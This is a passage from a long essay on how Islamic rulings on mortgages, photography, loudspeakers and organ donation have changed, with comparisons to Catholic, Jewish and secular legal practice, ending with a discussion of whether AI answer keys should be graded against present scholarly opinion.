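The English version on IslamOnline makes the further condition explicit, since it permits the mortgage only if the alternatives are unavailable.

Some jurists did change their minds in reaching this ruling. In a passage that al-Sawi quotes, the Council acknowledges that most muftis had forbidden such mortgages for about a quarter of a century, and explains that many enquiries from Muslims in the West led several muftis to reconsider.

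Two members, Muhammad al-Barazi of Denmark and Suhaib Hasan of London, signed a dissent and reported that two more agreed with it but had to leave before it was finished. The dissenters called the mortgage forbidden unless a family can find no suitable rented home, no interest-free loan and no other lawful way to buy. Their ruling is also conditional, though the condition is stricter, so a label of just "forbidden" would be incomplete.

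### Whether a family needs to own its home

The Council's first ground was that need can be treated as necessity, and it argued for the need mostly by listing the problems with renting. A tenant can pay for thirty years and own nothing. His landlord may evict him if his family grows or his income stops in old age. An owner can choose a house near a mosque and an Islamic school. Muslims in Europe also told the Council that mortgage payments were about the same as rent, and sometimes lower.

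Al-Sawi objects that people need a home but don't need to own one. He relies on al-Juwayni, an eleventh-century jurist who asked what people might do if nothing lawful were left on earth. Even then, al-Juwayni allowed only what prevents real harm, not extra comfort or benefit. He also noted that a bankrupt man keeps clothes suited to his standing but not his house, because he can usually rent shelter cheaply.

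This objection defeats much of the Council's list. Paying rent for thirty years without owning a home at the end is a financial disadvantage, which al-Juwayni would not have counted as hardship. Eviction in old age comes much closer to that, but the risk depends on rents and tenancy law. These vary across Europe, yet the Council treated all European countries alike.

Al-Sawi also concedes that a family may take the mortgage, after consulting a scholar, if renting causes clear hardship, for example because the family is very large. So he and the Council agree that hardship can justify an interest-based loan, but they disagree about whether a council should declare the hardship general or a scholar should check it case by case.

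He has another objection, which would apply even if the need were general. Older jurists used need to excuse contracts that broke an analogy or a general principle, as leases do, but they required necessity to override a prohibition as explicit as the one on riba.

The Council answered that taking interest is forbidden in itself, while paying interest is forbidden only because it leads to someone taking it. When the law forbids something only because of what it leads to, need can make it permissible. For example, the law forbids a man to look at women outside his family, partly because of where it may lead, but a male doctor may look at a female patient.

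Al-Sawi replies with a hadith that curses the person who takes riba, the one who pays it, the scribe and the two witnesses. Another version adds, "They are equal." But equal guilt doesn't show that paying riba is forbidden in itself, because the scribe is under the same curse, and writing a contract is surely forbidden only because it facilitates the loan.

His better evidence is a resolution from a 1965 conference in Cairo, attended by delegates from thirty-five countries. The resolution held that nothing can justify lending at interest, but that necessity can justify borrowing. The Council could therefore cite it for treating borrowers more leniently than lenders, but not for letting them borrow out of need that falls short of necessity.

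Al-Sawi also warned that the argument would be applied to more than houses. He imagined a student who needs a loan for his degree, then one for his wedding, then one for a car to drive to the mosque. He was partly right, since the argument has been extended to student loans. Kamali, in *Jurisprudence of Minorities (Fiqh al-Aqaliyyat) Revisited*, describes a 2009 study in the Council's journal in which Salim al-Sheikhi, a Council member, argued that if need justifies a mortgage, it justifies a student loan even more. This doesn't show that the argument is wrong, because a degree may be a real need. The study was one member's work, so a label shouldn't record it as a ruling of the Council.

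### The Hanafi view of contracts abroad

The Council's second ground was an old Hanafi opinion. Abu Hanifa, the school's founder, and his student al-Shaybani held that a Muslim may deal in riba with non-Muslims in *dar al-harb*, the "land of war". The Council took this term to cover every country outside the lands of Islam.

Al-Sawi points out that the two grounds are inconsistent. The transaction is lawful for anyone, rich or poor, on the Hanafi view, but forbidden except in hardship on the argument from need. If the Hanafi view were enough, a Muslim in Paris could take out mortgages on five houses, and the Council's conditions would be pointless.

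The ruling has to rest on the argument from need, because its conditions come only from that argument. A jurist may still give two independent arguments for one conclusion, and the Council adds that need would permit the mortgage even if the Hanafi argument failed.

The most damaging objection is that Abu Hanifa's reasoning allows a Muslim to receive extra money, but a mortgage requires him to pay it. Abu Hanifa reasoned that the property of people in enemy territory is free for a Muslim to take, provided he doesn't cheat them. If they willingly give him two coins for one, he may keep the extra coin. Nothing in this reasoning makes the Muslim's own property free for a bank to take.

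The Council replied that early Hanafi texts set no such limit, and that the buyer benefits because he ends up with a house. The argument from the texts has some merit, since even Ibn al-Humam, the later Hanafi on whom al-Sawi relies, admitted that the school's general wording covers both paying and receiving interest, though its reasoning covers only receiving it. The argument from benefit fails because it would let a Muslim pay interest on any loan that left him better off, and the Hanafi limit would then mean almost nothing.

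Al-Sawi also says that the Hanafi opinion rests on a weak hadith and that the other schools reject the opinion. This matters to a Shafi'i or a Maliki, but a Hanafi already knows that the other schools disagree. He might find Atiq al-Qasimi more persuasive. Al-Qasimi, an Indian jurist, reportedly told a conference in Detroit that Hanafis in India live among Hindus and still don't follow Abu Hanifa on this point.

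Finally, the Council argued that Muslims in Europe don't have to establish Islamic financial law, because they have no power over the economy. The Council said they have to follow only the rules that concern them personally, such as those on food and marriage. Al-Sawi objects that signing a loan is personal too. A Muslim in Dublin can't close the city's pork butchers, but he can decline to buy pork, and he can decline a mortgage in the same way. This objection succeeds, but it doesn't address the argument from need.

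### Detroit, and whether one council can displace another

Three weeks later, on 19–22 November 1999, the League of Shari'ah Scholars of North America held a conference in Detroit. Most participants agreed that a Muslim may take a bank mortgage on a home to live in when no Islamic alternative is available. Their resolution relied on need alone and left out the Hanafi opinion. Al-Sawi suspects this was because Muslims in America did not want the world to read that they considered their neighbours' property free to take.

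The opponents complained about the procedure as well as the ruling. Mahmud al-Tahhan, a hadith lecturer from Kuwait, named twelve of them, including the Syrian jurist Wahbah al-Zuhayli, and said they made up most of the specialists invited from abroad. He claimed that economists and teachers had taken part in the decision, that members saw no statistics on the need for mortgages, and that the organisers broke a promise to print the opponents' names. These claims come from the losing side, and al-Sawi repeats many of them only as allegations.

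The complaints matter because of a rule that only an equal or greater collective ruling can revoke a collective ruling. In a foreword to al-Sawi's book, the jurist Ali al-Salus quoted Qaradawi's own statement of this rule. Qaradawi had used it against a former mufti of Egypt who permitted bank interest, citing the Cairo conference of 1965. Al-Salus used it against Qaradawi's council. He added that the fiqh academy in Jeddah, which he advised, had already told Muslims in Washington not to buy homes with interest-bearing loans.

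The Council contradicted Cairo's requirement that the borrower face necessity. Cairo was a much larger gathering, so Qaradawi's rule seems to count against him. The Council could say that it revoked nothing, since it confirmed that interest is riba and added an exception, but that is true only of the general prohibition.

But the rule doesn't define "greater", which could mean more jurists, more countries or better qualifications. The rule also can't change the European Council's position. A grader who marked "the European Council permits it, on conditions" wrong because a body in Cairo outranks the Council in Dublin would be treating a question about the Council's position as one about Islam in general.

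### Stockholm, and the councils now

European Muslims remained divided over the ruling. For *A fatwa and its dialectics* (2019), Uriya Shavit did fieldwork in three Islamic centres in Stockholm and found disagreement among both imams and ordinary worshippers. The Council's keenest supporters and harshest critics handled the permission in their own ways, depending on how they saw local Muslims' circumstances. Three centres can't represent all of Europe, but the finding suggests that an answer key based on the Council's text would often misstate what a particular mosque tells its members.

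A key-writer should still cite the European Council's 1999 text, and should include the date unless he can confirm that the Council hasn't revised it. The facts have changed in some countries. According to *Halal mortgages* (2024), an overview by the law firm Torys, Britain has five licensed Islamic banks and more than twenty conventional banks that offer Islamic products. A London family that one of these banks would accept can probably no longer rely on the 1999 permission, even if the Council hasn't revised the text.

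The Assembly of Muslim Jurists of America (AMJA), where al-Sawi later became secretary general, is stricter about interest. Its *Recommendations of the 16th Annual Imams’ Conference on Contemporary Financial Issues* (2019) allow an interest-based loan only when a specific person faces necessity. A low income isn't enough, and moving to another country makes no difference. These were recommendations for AMJA's scholars to approve or adjust, so they are weaker evidence than a final resolution.

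Its fatwa committee met in 2014 to rule on home financiers in the United States and has since reviewed companies in Canada one by one. In a *murabaha* contract, the company buys the house and resells it to the family at a higher price, paid in instalments. In a diminishing partnership, the company and the family buy the house together, and the family gradually buys the company's share.

The arrangement differs from a mortgage in who owns the house and bears the risk, but the monthly payment may be about the same. Suppose a company buys a house for $400,000 and resells it to a family for $700,000, paid over 25 years. The family pays about $2,333 a month, almost exactly what an ordinary 5% mortgage for the full $400,000 would cost over the same period.

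AMJA (2025) found that several Canadian contracts avoid explicit riba but contain defects. For example, the company Manzil appears to own the house only on paper before reselling it, because a full purchase would mean paying tax twice. AMJA permits such contracts in cases of need and forbids those that merely copy an interest-bearing loan. It warns that any change in the contracts may change the ruling. On 1 June 2026, it added a similar permission for another company, EQRAZ, also only in cases of need.

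AMJA now calls home ownership a general need for Muslims in Canada, which is close to what the European Council argued in 1999. But AMJA excuses only the flaws in an Islamic contract because of this need, while the Council excused interest itself.

When a contract has no serious flaw, AMJA doesn't mention need. In *Neeyah Home Financing* (2026), AMJA's committee approved an American company's diminishing partnership because it relies only on investors' money and shares costs and proceeds with the buyer. This permission is also conditional, but it depends on the company keeping to those terms.

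Muzammil Siddiqi, who has chaired the Fiqh Council of North America, gives a different condition. According to the summary of his answer in AboutIslam's *Buying House on Mortgage in Islam* (2023), someone may take a mortgage if they can't rent a suitable house in a proper location or if the rent is too high. Under this condition, a fall in rents could end the permission. This is Siddiqi's own opinion, and recording it as the Fiqh Council's position for 2026 would require a resolution to support it.

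### One family in Edmonton

Al Rashid Mosque in Edmonton announced what it called Alberta's first halal mortgage, a 25-year murabaha that a subsidiary of Servus Credit Union would offer from autumn 2025. Suppose the mortgage became available on time, no other Islamic lender had served the city before, and the lender would accept a family that owns no house and can't afford one without borrowing. The table shows whether the family may take an ordinary interest-based mortgage.

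| Ruling | Before, if they can rent a suitable flat | Before, if no landlord will take so many children | After the Islamic lender opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit majority, 1999 | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Al-Sawi, 2001 | Forbidden | Allowed, after consulting a scholar | Forbidden |
| AMJA's imams, 2019 | Forbidden | Allowed, as necessity | Forbidden |

All three verdicts can change without any jurist changing his view. The rulings differ only for the family with a suitable flat, and only before the lender opens. A test that covered only the present would miss this difference and might make it look as if Detroit and al-Sawi agree.

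The last column also depends on what counts as an alternative. In *Financing house purchase in the west*, a questioner found Islamic finance in the United States very expensive. The Detroit resolution requires an alternative that meets the buyer's need, but doesn't specify how much more it can cost.

The contract also has to be Islamic. A board led by the mosque certified the Servus product, but AMJA might judge it differently. In February 2025 it told another Canadian company, AYA, that its contract needed fundamental changes. If a jurist considers the only available product a disguised loan, then the family still has no alternative, and under the Detroit rule he would allow the ordinary mortgage. A jurist who is stricter about Islamic finance would therefore permit conventional mortgages more often.

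If the family had bought with an ordinary mortgage in 2024, the new lender wouldn't make that purchase wrong in hindsight, because the verdict depends on the circumstances when they signed. AMJA's imams, who reject the Detroit view, say that someone who relied on a permissive ruling has not sinned, but should try to refinance with an Islamic company or pay the loan off faster.

Some Muslims never used the permission. MPR News' *New Islamic mortgages now available in Minnesota* (2009) describes Nawawi Sheikh, a Somali-American who hated moving but kept renting until a state programme offered him an Islamic loan. The programme gave him a way to buy without changing his view of conventional mortgages. Maurer, who wrote a book on Islamic mortgages in the United States, argues that American government and bureaucracy have changed Muslims' understanding of Islamic law there as much as religious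 scholarship has. In Edmonton, too, the provincial government helped launch the product that the family's verdict depends on.

### Catholic teaching on interest

The Catholic Church went through a similar change, but its permission widened over time. In *Vix Pervenit*, a 1745 encyclical to the bishops of Italy, Pope Benedict XIV condemned any profit charged for a loan itself, even if the interest was low or the borrower was rich. But he accepted that a lender might have a separate reason to ask for more than he lent, such as a loss he suffered by lending.

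The American legal historian John Noonan traced these reasons in *The Scholastic Analysis of Usury* (1957). Theologians argued for centuries over whether a lender could charge for the profit he gave up by not investing the money himself. This loss doesn't arise in a village with nothing to invest in, but almost every lender in a commercial economy incurs it. The rule against profit on the loan itself could therefore stay in place while more and more lenders became free to charge.

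In the 1830s, bishops asked Rome what to do about people who lent at the moderate rates the civil law allowed. Roman offices replied that confessors should not trouble these lenders if they were ready to obey any later decision by the Holy See. Yet in 1836 one of these offices, the Holy Office, extended *Vix Pervenit* to the whole Church. An answer key for that year should say that Rome still condemned usury but told confessors not to trouble such lenders. It should not say that Rome approved of interest, because the replies left the question of principle open.

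The European Council excused the borrower because he had no lawful alternative, so its permission covers fewer borrowers as Islamic lenders spread. Rome's replies concerned the lender, and the main reason for giving him no penance became more common as economies grew. Catholic teaching was more lenient toward borrowers from the start. Thomas Aquinas had already allowed a person in need to borrow from someone who made a practice of lending at interest, because the sin was the lender's.

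## Whether the earlier ruling was wrong

A changed ruling doesn't by itself show that the earlier one was wrong. The Edmonton family gets a new verdict because a lender opened, and no jurist had made a mistake. By contrast, the council in the prayer-mat example banned the mat because a laboratory had mixed up its samples. A model describing such a history has to choose among wordings that mean different things, such as "jurists used to forbid it", "jurists wrongly forbade it" and "some jurists still forbid it".

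### One right answer or several

Sunni legal theorists debated whether two qualified jurists who reason carefully and reach opposite verdicts can both be right. Fallibilists hold that God has one ruling for each case, so at least one of the two jurists has made an excusable error. Infallibilists hold that both are right. According to *The Classical Juristic Debate on Whether Every Mujtahid was Correct* (2023), an appendix to a book on Sufis and Islamic law, the infallibilists were really claiming that there is no right answer to find where the revealed texts leave room for disagreement.

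Both camps accept that ijtihad has limits. Kamali explains in *Principles of Islamic Jurisprudence* that it doesn't extend to matters that a clear text has settled, such as the ban on murder, or to things people can perceive with their senses. A jurist must also search for evidence as hard as he can, and his opinion is void if he misses evidence he could have found. So even an infallibilist can say that the laboratory was wrong about the pig fat.

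Fallibilists can quote a hadith in which a judge who exercises ijtihad earns two rewards if he is right and one if he errs. The word "errs" seems to imply that there was a correct answer that he failed to find. An infallibilist can reply that the judge may have erred about the facts, as when lying witnesses lead him to give a field to the wrong man.

In a traditional comparison, several travellers have to pray at night and can't tell where Mecca is. Each works out the direction as well as he can, and they end up facing different ways. A fallibilist would say that most of them got it wrong, since Mecca is in only one place. An infallibilist would say that they all did what God asked, which was only to follow their best judgment. Both descriptions are true of the travellers, because there is a real city as well as a duty to look for it. The two camps disagree about whether a disputed legal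 question likewise has a correct answer that exists apart from the duty to look for it.

The sources also disagree about which camp is larger. *The Classical Juristic Debate* reports that most scholars believed in one correct answer but respected other careful opinions because they thought nobody could be certain of it. *Ijtihad Takhtiah or Taswib*, an article in a Shi'i journal, attributes the infallibilist view to most Sunni scholars and says that Shi'is accept the possibility of error. The first account is probably more reliable because it comes from a study of this dispute, while the second describes a rival tradition.

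A fallibilist would say that Muhammad Shafi was wrong at least once, either when he called loudspeaker prayers void or when he called them valid. An infallibilist can say that each verdict was right for him while he held it. Neither would blame him. If a model writes "Shafi was mistaken in 1938", its answer assumes both that the fallibilist view is correct and that the 1938 verdict was the wrong one.

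### Umar's two decisions

A jurist who changes his mind also has to decide what happens to people who relied on his old view. The usual answer is a maxim that Kamali translates as "ijtihad may not be overruled by its equivalent." The Majalla, the Ottoman civil code of the 1870s, has a shorter version in article 16, which *Maxims of Islamic Jurisprudence* translates as "One legal interpretation does not destroy another."

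Jurists trace the maxim to an inheritance case before Umar, the second caliph. A woman had died, leaving her husband, her mother, maternal half-brothers and full brothers. The Qur'an gives the husband a half, the mother a sixth and the half-brothers a third. Full brothers take whatever remains, which here is nothing. If she left 12,000 silver coins and had two brothers of each kind, each half-brother would receive 2,000.

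Umar had once decided a case this way, but this time he made all the brothers share the third equally, so that each would receive 1,000. In a well-known version of the story, the full brothers had told him to suppose their father was a stone, since they would still have the same mother as the others. (Kamali describes them as brothers on the father's side only, but in the Arabic report in *Hadith 4126* they are full brothers, and their argument depends on the shared mother.) When a man reminded Umar of his earlier decision, he answered that the earlier case stood as he had decided it then, and the new case stood as he decided it now.

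The Sunni schools never settled which decision was better. Hanafis and Hanbalis follow the earlier one, while Malikis and Shafi'is follow the later one. Someone writing an answer key who assumed that Umar's later decision had replaced the earlier one would give the wrong answer for two of the four schools.

Kamali explains that without the maxim, a new opinion could undo an old judgment, a still newer opinion could undo the new one, and nobody could rely on a court. This is a good practical reason to leave the first family's estate alone, but it doesn't show that the first decision was right. The maxim also doesn't exempt a jurist who changes his mind from following his new opinion in his own life. If he marries a woman without her guardian's consent and later concludes that such marriages are invalid, he has to annul his own marriage.

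Judgments that break the law are an exception. Umar wrote to one of his judges, Abu Musa al-Ash'ari, that having already given a judgment should not stop him from retracting it, because retracting is better than persisting in injustice. Kamali reconciles this letter with the inheritance case by applying the letter to judgments that violate the law and the maxim to differences of opinion. This distinction works when both sides agree which kind of case they have. But al-Albani thought that permitting photographs contradicted the hadiths, while his opponents thought they were reading the same hadiths differently.

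### Fatwas that change with the times

A fatwa can also change without anyone changing his mind about the law. The Egyptian jurist al-Qarafi, who died in 1285, told muftis not to cling to what is written in books all their lives. He adds, in the translation in Akram Nadwi's *Importance of Context in Religious Fatwas*, that a mufti should ask a visitor from another region about the customs there and base his answer on them. Ibn al-Qayyim, a Damascus jurist of the following century, wrote that the fatwa changes "with the change of time, place, custom, and circumstance". In the passage translated in Abu Amina Elias' *Ibn Qayyim on Fatwa* (2014), he warns that swindlers will fool a mufti who doesn't know how people behave. Article 39 of the Majalla generalizes the idea into a maxim that the terms of the law vary with the times.

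IslamWay's *Understanding Imam Ibn al Qayyim's Statement* reports that Abu Hanifa let a buyer purchase a house after seeing only one room, because builders in Iraq then made all the rooms alike. His students required the buyer to see more, because by their time rooms differed in size and shape. Both answers were right for the houses of their day. Place can matter as much as time. A court witness must have an upright character, and Yaqeen Institute's *A Sober Second Thought* cites the fourteenth-century jurist al-Shatibi, who observed that going bareheaded damaged a man's standing in the eastern lands but not in North Africa.

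Jurists read Article 39 narrowly, though its wording seems to allow any ruling to be revised. Ali Haydar, an Ottoman judge who wrote a commentary on the code, limited it to rulings based on custom and habit, according to IslamWeb's *The change of rules should not be denied due to time change*. Article 14 of the same code rules out interpretation where the text is clear. *Hukum Berubah Mengikut Perubahan Masa dan Tempat*, from the Mufti of the Federal Territories' Office, a Malaysian state body, makes a similar distinction and treats the duty to pray and the ban on alcohol as fixed. It quotes al-Shatibi's argument that God's original command doesn't change even when its application does. For example, a boy has no religious duties until puberty, but the law doesn't change when he acquires them.

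It can be hard to tell whether a ruling rests on custom. Brown's *How Much Does Islamic Law Change When Customs Change?* compares two rules about men's clothes. Muhammad condemned robes that trailed in the dust and made clear that he objected to the display of wealth, so most scholars see nothing wrong with modern trousers that reach below the ankle. He also forbade men to wear silk but gave no explicit reason, so the ban has survived even where silk is no longer a sign of wealth.

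Abu Hanifa's student Abu Yusuf went further than most. Muhammad had told people to exchange gold by weight, but Abu Yusuf held that this rule should follow custom if traders began to measure gold another way. Brown reports that almost all Hanafis rejected this opinion for a thousand years, and a sixteenth-century Ottoman scholar called it weak. Ibn Abidin, an influential Hanafi in nineteenth-century Damascus, then defended it because it helped prevent usury.

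Jurists sometimes attribute too much to changed circumstances. The Malaysian office attributes the differences between al-Shafi'i's old and new opinions to his move from Iraq to Egypt. But Kamali mentions that al-Shafi'i revised his view on whether worshippers must recite the Qur'an's opening chapter behind the imam, and it is hard to see how moving to Egypt would have affected that. He may have reconsidered the evidence. Changed circumstances are an attractive explanation for a later jurist because they let him abandon a great predecessor's ruling without saying the predecessor was wrong.

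### Whether a later consensus cancels an old disagreement

Sunni theorists treat the unanimous agreement of qualified jurists as binding, and most say that such agreement can end a dispute that an earlier generation left open. Amunpuri's *Validity of Consensus (Ijmāʿ) After Scholarly Disagreement* quotes the thirteenth-century scholar al-Nawawi, who considered this the more correct view. He was discussing funeral prayers, at which one of Muhammad's companions had called out "God is great" five times, although jurists later agreed on four.

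Opponents argue that the earlier jurists, by disagreeing, had accepted that a Muslim could follow either side, and that nobody can take this choice away afterwards. They add that opinions don't die with the people who held them. Defenders reply that the choice existed only while the question was open. Many Sunni theorists believe that God protects the whole community from agreeing on an error. A fallibilist who shares this belief and accepts the defenders' reply can conclude from a later consensus, though not from a majority, that the abandoned opinion was false from the start.

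This makes "consensus" a strong word, and jurists sometimes use it too early. The Muis booklet on organ donation quotes a 1989 fatwa in which Egypt's mufti, Muhammad Tantawi, claimed a consensus of jurists for donation by the living and from the dead. Two years earlier al-Sha'rawi, Egypt's famous television preacher, had published an article against donation, and Shafi's ban was still in circulation. None of the four histories, not even the loudspeaker's, has ended in a consensus in the strict sense.

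### Minority opinions in Jewish law

The Mishnah, the rabbinic law code from around the year 200, often preserves the opinion that lost. Eduyot 1:5, a passage in one of its tractates, explains that although the law follows the majority, a later court may approve of the lone opinion and rely on it. It adds that a court can't annul another court's ruling unless it is greater in both wisdom and number. In the next paragraph, Rabbi Judah gives almost the opposite reason for preserving the losing view. If someone claims to have inherited it as a tradition, people can use the record to show him that it already lost.

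Commentators disagreed about how much freedom this gives a later court. Abraham ben David, a rabbi in twelfth-century Provence, thought that a recorded minority opinion allows a later court to depart from the old majority even if it isn't greater than the earlier court. Maimonides held that a later high court may reject an earlier court's reading of the Torah even if the earlier court was greater, because Deuteronomy tells people to go to the judge of their own time. But he held that a later court can repeal an earlier court's decree only if it is the greater of the two.

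Jewish law also has a rule that judges follow later authorities over earlier ones. The usual reason is that later rabbis knew what earlier ones had written and still decided otherwise. Moses Isserles, a leading rabbi in sixteenth-century Krakow, therefore made an exception. A judge need not follow the later authorities if an old responsum comes to light that they never saw, since they might have changed their minds had they read it. The date of a ruling matters here mainly as evidence of what its author had read.

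A rabbi can follow these rules without thinking that the losing side said something false. In a Talmudic account of a long dispute between the schools of Hillel and Shammai, a heavenly voice declares that both spoke the words of the living God but that the law follows Hillel.

### How secular courts treat the old rule

English judges have faced this question in a dispute over money. In the 1980s the bank Kleinwort Benson made contracts called interest-rate swaps with several local councils, including Lincoln. Banks and councils generally assumed these contracts were valid. In 1991 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held in another case that councils had no power to make them. Kleinwort Benson asked for its money back, arguing that it had paid under a mistake about the law.

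In Kleinwort Benson v Lincoln City Council (1998), the Lords accepted by three votes to two that the bank had made a mistake. The majority acknowledged that judges develop the law, but reasoned that a court's decision applies to past events as well as future ones, so a payment made in the 1980s fell under the law as the Lords stated it in 1991. Lord Browne-Wilkinson dissented. He argued that "retrospection cannot falsify history", so if lawyers had a settled view when the bank paid, the bank wasn't mistaken at the time.

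Some courts avoid the problem by prospective overruling, which changes a rule only for the future. In Golak Nath v State of Punjab (1967), India's Supreme Court held that Parliament could not amend the constitution to take away fundamental rights, but it left the existing amendments in force because land reforms across the country depended on them. Umar's answer in the inheritance case is closer to the ordinary principle that a final judgment stays final, although it sounds like prospective overruling. This is because he didn't say which rule he would apply if a woman had died before he changed his mind but her estate reached him afterwards.

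Courts treat blame separately from error. In 1947 two patients at a hospital in Chesterfield were paralysed after spinal injections. The hospital had stored the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, and the trial judge found that phenol had seeped in through invisible cracks. The first published warning about this danger appeared in 1951. In Roe v Minister of Health (1954), the Court of Appeal held that the staff had not been negligent, and Lord Justice Denning wrote that the court must not look at the 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles". In 1990 an anaesthetist, C. D. D. Hutter, argued that phenol was probably not the cause and that acid left over from cleaning a steriliser was more likely. If he was right, the explanation that corrected the staff's beliefs was itself wrong, much like the report of pig fat in the prayer mat.

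### Five causes of change

In a footnote to its booklet, Muis lists ten kinds of change that permit a new fatwa, including changes in place, custom, information, needs and "opinion and thought". A mufti can use the list to decide when he may reconsider a fatwa. It is less useful for judging whether the old fatwa was wrong, because it includes both new information, which may show that the fatwa was mistaken, and new customs, which don't. A shorter list of five causes is easier to use.

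| Cause of the change | What to say of the old answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected facts | False, though often excusable | The prayer-mat ban of 1960 |
| Changed circumstances | True then | Seeing one room before buying a house |
| A lapsed condition | True then, and true again if the condition returns | Friday prayer before noon in Singapore |
| A new reading of the law | False if there is one right answer and the new reading has found it; often still a live view | Umar's first inheritance decision |
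| A shift in who has authority | Not shown to be false; usually a live view elsewhere | Saleh al-Fawzan's appointment as Saudi grand mufti |

We can tell corrected facts from changed circumstances by asking whether the jurist would have ruled the same way if he had known everything that was true that day. The council would not have banned the mat in 1960 if it had known what was in the spray, so that case involves corrected facts. Abu Hanifa would still have let the buyer see only one room, because the other rooms were the same at the time, so his case involves changed circumstances.

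A lapsed condition differs from other changed circumstances because the jurist stated in advance what the ruling depended on. In June 2020 Singapore's Fatwa Committee allowed mosques to hold Friday prayers before the sun passed its highest point, so they could fit in several small sessions during the pandemic. Muis' *Explanation by the Fatwa Committee on the Fatwa Friday Prayer before zawal* limits the permission to the pandemic and to the times of year when noon comes late. The Shafi'i school considers a Friday prayer this early invalid, so the committee followed the leading Hanbali opinion. The answer "allowed" was therefore right for Singapore in 2020 and became wrong when the pandemic ended, though a Hanbali could have given it in any year.

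In a new reading, a jurist understands the law differently while the facts and circumstances stay the same. A shift in authority doesn't require anyone to change his mind. For example, Al-Fawzan's appointment gave his strict opinion on photographs more weight in Saudi Arabia without adding any argument for it.

An old answer counts as a current minority view only if qualified jurists still give or defend it. Ali (2019), in *Our Bodies Belong to God, So What?*, describes a popular opinion that Muslims may receive organs but not donate them, and he found no scholarly text supporting it. A model could report that many people believe this, but it shouldn't present it as a position of Islamic jurists.

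### The causes in the four histories

In the loudspeaker case, the Haqqaniya muftis' ruling fits a change caused by corrected facts. If they are right that the device carries the imam's own voice, prayers with a loudspeaker were already valid in 1938 and the ban was wrong. Thanvi would still have a good defence, because he had asked scientists and, like the hospital staff in Chesterfield, could not have read later research. Shafi himself seems more likely to have changed his reading of the rule about relayed calls, but this is doubtful because it depends on one historian's interpretation. A careful model would write that Shafi later held the prayer valid, without claiming that he had misunderstood the physics.

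The ruling on photography changed mainly through a new reading by al-Muti'i, though it is uncertain how much of the change came from his argument and how much from the standing of later scholars, such as Qaradawi, who adopted it. Digital cameras also changed the circumstances, but a ruling about pictures on a screen doesn't show that the old ruling about prints was wrong. A minority of Sunni jurists still hold that photographs are prohibited, and this is the main view at Deoband. Al-Albani understood the camera well enough and forbade photographs anyway, so "early jurists didn't understand the camera" would be a poor summary.

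Singapore's ruling on organ donation changed for several reasons. The committee's worry about poor results was reasonable in 1973 but became outdated as surgery improved, which is a change in circumstances. The committee also lacked information about kidney disease, which is closer to a case of corrected facts. Its later view of what God's ownership of the body implies is a new reading.

Muis compares its change of mind to how Abu Hanifa's students disagreed with their teacher because society had changed. The comparison fits the surgery but not the argument about ownership. According to Ali, al-Sha'rawi opposed transplants mainly because he held that the body is a trust from God, so nobody may give parts of it away. He made this ownership argument in 1987, a year after Singapore's committee had set it aside. Ali reports that most scholars "from Casablanca to Jakarta" now accept donation,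 with the Indian subcontinent as the main exception. So the 1973 verdict no longer holds in Singapore, but one of its reasons is still a minority view elsewhere.

Conventional mortgages are the clearest case of a lapsed condition when the question is about a particular family. Article 23 of the Majalla gives the general rule that a permission resting on an excuse ends when the excuse does. The European Council's break with the stricter fatwas in 1999 is harder to classify. The Council appealed to the hardships of Muslims in the West, but the earlier fatwas concerned the same people, so its permission looks more like a new reading. Al-Sawi and AMJA's imams still reject it, so a model that called the stricter answer outdated would be siding with the Council in an ongoing dispute.

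## Whether to grade answers against present opinion

A stored answer saying that Singapore's Fatwa Committee forbids kidney donation has been out of date since 1986. One remedy is to mark every answer against present opinion, which means the framework's current verdict or, where it is divided, all its current positions. The argument for this is short:

1. Someone who asks whether she may do something asks now and will act now.
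2. She wants to know what her own framework now holds.
3. Her framework now holds a position that a grader can find out.
4. A grader should give the best mark to the answer that tells her what she wants to know.

So the grader should mark against what the framework holds on the day of marking.

This works well for a woman filling in a donor form today. But a son may ask whether his late father went against the committee when he pledged his kidneys in 1980, and the current ruling is the wrong answer to that. A grader can exempt questions about the past, so they limit the rule but don't refute it. The other premises are harder to defend.

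### When opinion is divided or thin

The weakest premise of grading against present opinion is that the framework has a position a grader can find out. Ali listed eight Hanafi positions on organ donation, and nobody knows how many muftis hold each, so a grader who wants a single verdict has to guess which is the most common.

Even with a reliable count, an answer key that records only the majority position hides how divided the jurists are. Suppose 60% of a school's jurists allow something and 40% forbid it. If the key says only "allowed", a model gets full marks for "allowed" and nothing extra for mentioning the 40%. The same answer would get full marks if the split were 99 to 1, so the grading doesn't train the model to distinguish the two cases. A defender of grading against present opinion can rightly reply that opinion may be divided, and that the key should then include every position.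 But the grader must still decide how much to take off an answer that gives only one of them.

An early majority can also rest on far fewer independent judgments than its size suggests. Suppose nine muftis have ruled on a new device and seven forbid it. Five of those seven are pupils of a sixth and give his fatwa as their only reason. The seven fatwas then contain two independent judgments, the teacher's and that of the one mufti who isn't his pupil. If the two muftis who allow the device each reached that view alone, the independent judgments are evenly split. The loudspeaker ban of 1938 also began with very few muftis.

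A believer who asks about a new technology might prefer her tradition's considered view to the first rulings of a few jurists, but that view doesn't exist yet. An answer key can still record the best available answer, which is that few muftis have ruled, most of them follow one man, and they forbid the technology.

Many believers and muftis deliberately follow senior scholars, and a ruling can become a school's position because pupils repeat it. The pupils' fatwas are therefore still good evidence of what the school holds, though weak evidence that the ruling is right.

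### Careful answers that came too early

Suppose someone in 1980 had told a Singaporean that she could pledge her kidneys because necessity permits what is normally forbidden. A grader using the opinion of the time would have marked this wrong. A model trained on that mark would have learned to avoid the argument, but six years later the committee adopted nearly the same one.

The defender can fairly reply that the answer lost its mark for misreporting the committee. An answer that said "The committee forbids it, but there is a serious argument from necessity on the other side" would have been accurate in 1980 and still included the argument. The mufti of 1958 in the prayer-mat example could have protected himself the same way.

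Minority views that will win are also hard to tell from those that will lose until the outcome is known. Al-Albani argued carefully against photographs, but most Sunni jurists still permitted them. A grader who gave extra marks for dissent would probably reward many more failed views than successful ones.

This reply works only if the grader lets a model mention the minority opinion without losing marks. If the answer key contains only a verdict and the grader marks down anything more, training will still teach the model to leave out the arguments.

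### Whether models could freeze an opinion

Contrary to the argument's premise, developers use grades to train models as well as to measure them, and people may take their opinions from those models. If the models keep repeating the present view, it may last longer than it otherwise would.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied a general form of this worry in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. They call it lock-in when one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives shrink or vanish. They hypothesize that models learn people's beliefs and repeat them back, which makes people more confident, and that the next models then learn from these more confident people.

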